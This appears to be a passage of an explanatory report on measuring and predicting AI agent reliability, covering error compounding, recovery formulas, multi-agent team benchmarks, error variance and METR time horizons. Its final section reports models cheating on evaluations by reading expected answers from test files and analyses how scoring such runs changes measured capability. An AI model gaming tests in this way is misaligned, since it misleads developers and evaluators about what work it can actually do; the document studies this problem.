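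Evidence also suggests that the failure rate can rise during a task. Albayaydh and colleagues describe research on programming agents whose performance fell faster and faster as conversations grew longer. If the failure rate were constant, the decline would slow. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of still being on track falls by 39 percentage points over the first 50 steps and by 24 over the next 50. The agents in that research reread files, repeated tool calls that had already failed, and wrote redundant summaries that left less room for useful information.

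A model's own earlier errors may be part of the cause. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when the context contained their earlier ones. Errors snowball in a similar way in long answers, but an agent's mistake may also have changed the environment.

Recovery has the opposite effect. If an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps but notices and repairs half of them, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. A roughly constant rate could therefore come from two effects that happen to cancel out, and would change if developers improved recovery.

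Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose a formula for recovery after failed tool calls. It combines the share of runs that succeed, $R$, with their cost in tokens, $C$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$E=\frac{R}{1+0.5\,C},\qquad \text{predicted regret}=10\,(1-E)$$

Regret is the extra loss compared with the best possible way of recovering. If 80% of runs succeed at a cost of 0.4, $E$ is about 0.67 and the predicted regret is 3.3. The researchers tested four open models with 8 to 32 billion weights and report predictions within 5% of the observed regret. They expect the formula to hold only while tool failures have a stable pattern and low variance.

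This is hard to accept as a law yet. Nobody knows the best possible way of recovering, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu measured regret against the best method they had tested. That method has an observed regret of zero by definition, but the formula can match this only if every run of the method succeeds at no cost.

### Predicting how well a team of agents will do

Kim and colleagues tried to predict success rates directly. They tested nine language models, alone and in four kinds of team, on six benchmarks. One model was unavailable for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. All had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, so the members of a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself.

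| Benchmark | Single agent | Best type of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Teams did best when they could divide the work. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before, and teams used much of their budget on messages about jobs that needed only a few actions. Kim and colleagues conclude that a team tends to do worse than a single agent when that agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The office tasks are a partial exception, since the best type of team did slightly better than a single agent whose success rate was well above 45%.

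They then fitted a formula with 20 parameters to the success rates. It included the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, and measures of coordination such as how many messages the agents exchanged. On configurations left out of the fit, the formula explained about 37% of the variation in success ($R^2 = 0.373$). A formula with four parameters, based on ability, tools and number of agents, explained about 36% ($R^2 = 0.360$). The measures of coordination and their interactions therefore improved the predictions very little.

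Some of the variation may be unexplained because the researchers gave each type of team a single value for each measure of coordination and used it on every benchmark. These values could distinguish the types of team but could not capture whether a team communicated well on one task and badly on another. Random error also accounts for some of the unexplained variation. On two benchmarks, each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so a measured score of 50% could have come from a true success rate of 30% or 70%.

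The formula was better at choosing an arrangement than at predicting scores. It picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. But these configurations came from benchmarks used to fit the formula, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting absolute success rates on an unfamiliar benchmark is still difficult. Scaling laws for loss can extend a smooth curve to a larger model of the same kind, but no comparable curve connects performance on office tasks to performance in Minecraft.

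The results also complicate the idea that errors simply multiply. Overall, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Yet according to records of the agents' work, teams whose agents didn't check one another's work amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. In the fitted formula, error amplification had no clear effect of its own.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

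A success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails in the same way each time. Suppose a user asks an agent to order 10 chairs, and we repeat the request from the same starting point. One agent orders 12 every time. Another orders 8 in half the runs and 12 in the rest. Both have an average squared error of 4, but only the second gives the right answer on average. Statisticians separate the two parts of the error:

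$$\text{average squared error}=(\text{average answer}-\text{correct answer})^2+\text{variance}$$

The first agent's error is entirely consistent and the second's is entirely inconsistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) split AI models' errors in this way and found that the inconsistent share grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting. In several of its settings, errors were also less consistent in larger models than in smaller ones.

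Separating consistent errors from inconsistent ones could help a common theory, because the two call for different explanations. A consistent error may come from the training data or the objective, and would probably return in every run. An inconsistent error must involve something that varies between runs, such as random sampling or a tool that fails occasionally. Developers can reduce inconsistent errors by combining several answers. This works only if mistakes do no harm before the answers are compared, so it can't correct an order that an agent has already placed.

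### What counts as success

All these measurements depend on someone judging whether the agent succeeded, which is increasingly difficult. METR's first analysis found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

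METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider the estimates robust.

The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's measured time horizon even when its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person ten hours. It solves 45 properly, cheats on 15 by finding the expected answers in the test files, and fails the other 40. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 53% if we leave those runs out. The 50% time horizon is therefore below ten hours under the first rule and above ten hours under the other two.

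Counting cheating as failure is sensible for a developer who wants to know how much useful work the model will do. Leaving out the runs where the model cheated assumes it would have solved the same share of those tasks honestly as it did of the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. Counting those runs as successes measures how well the model satisfies the scorer. A theory could predict one of these three success rates accurately and still be wrong about the other two.
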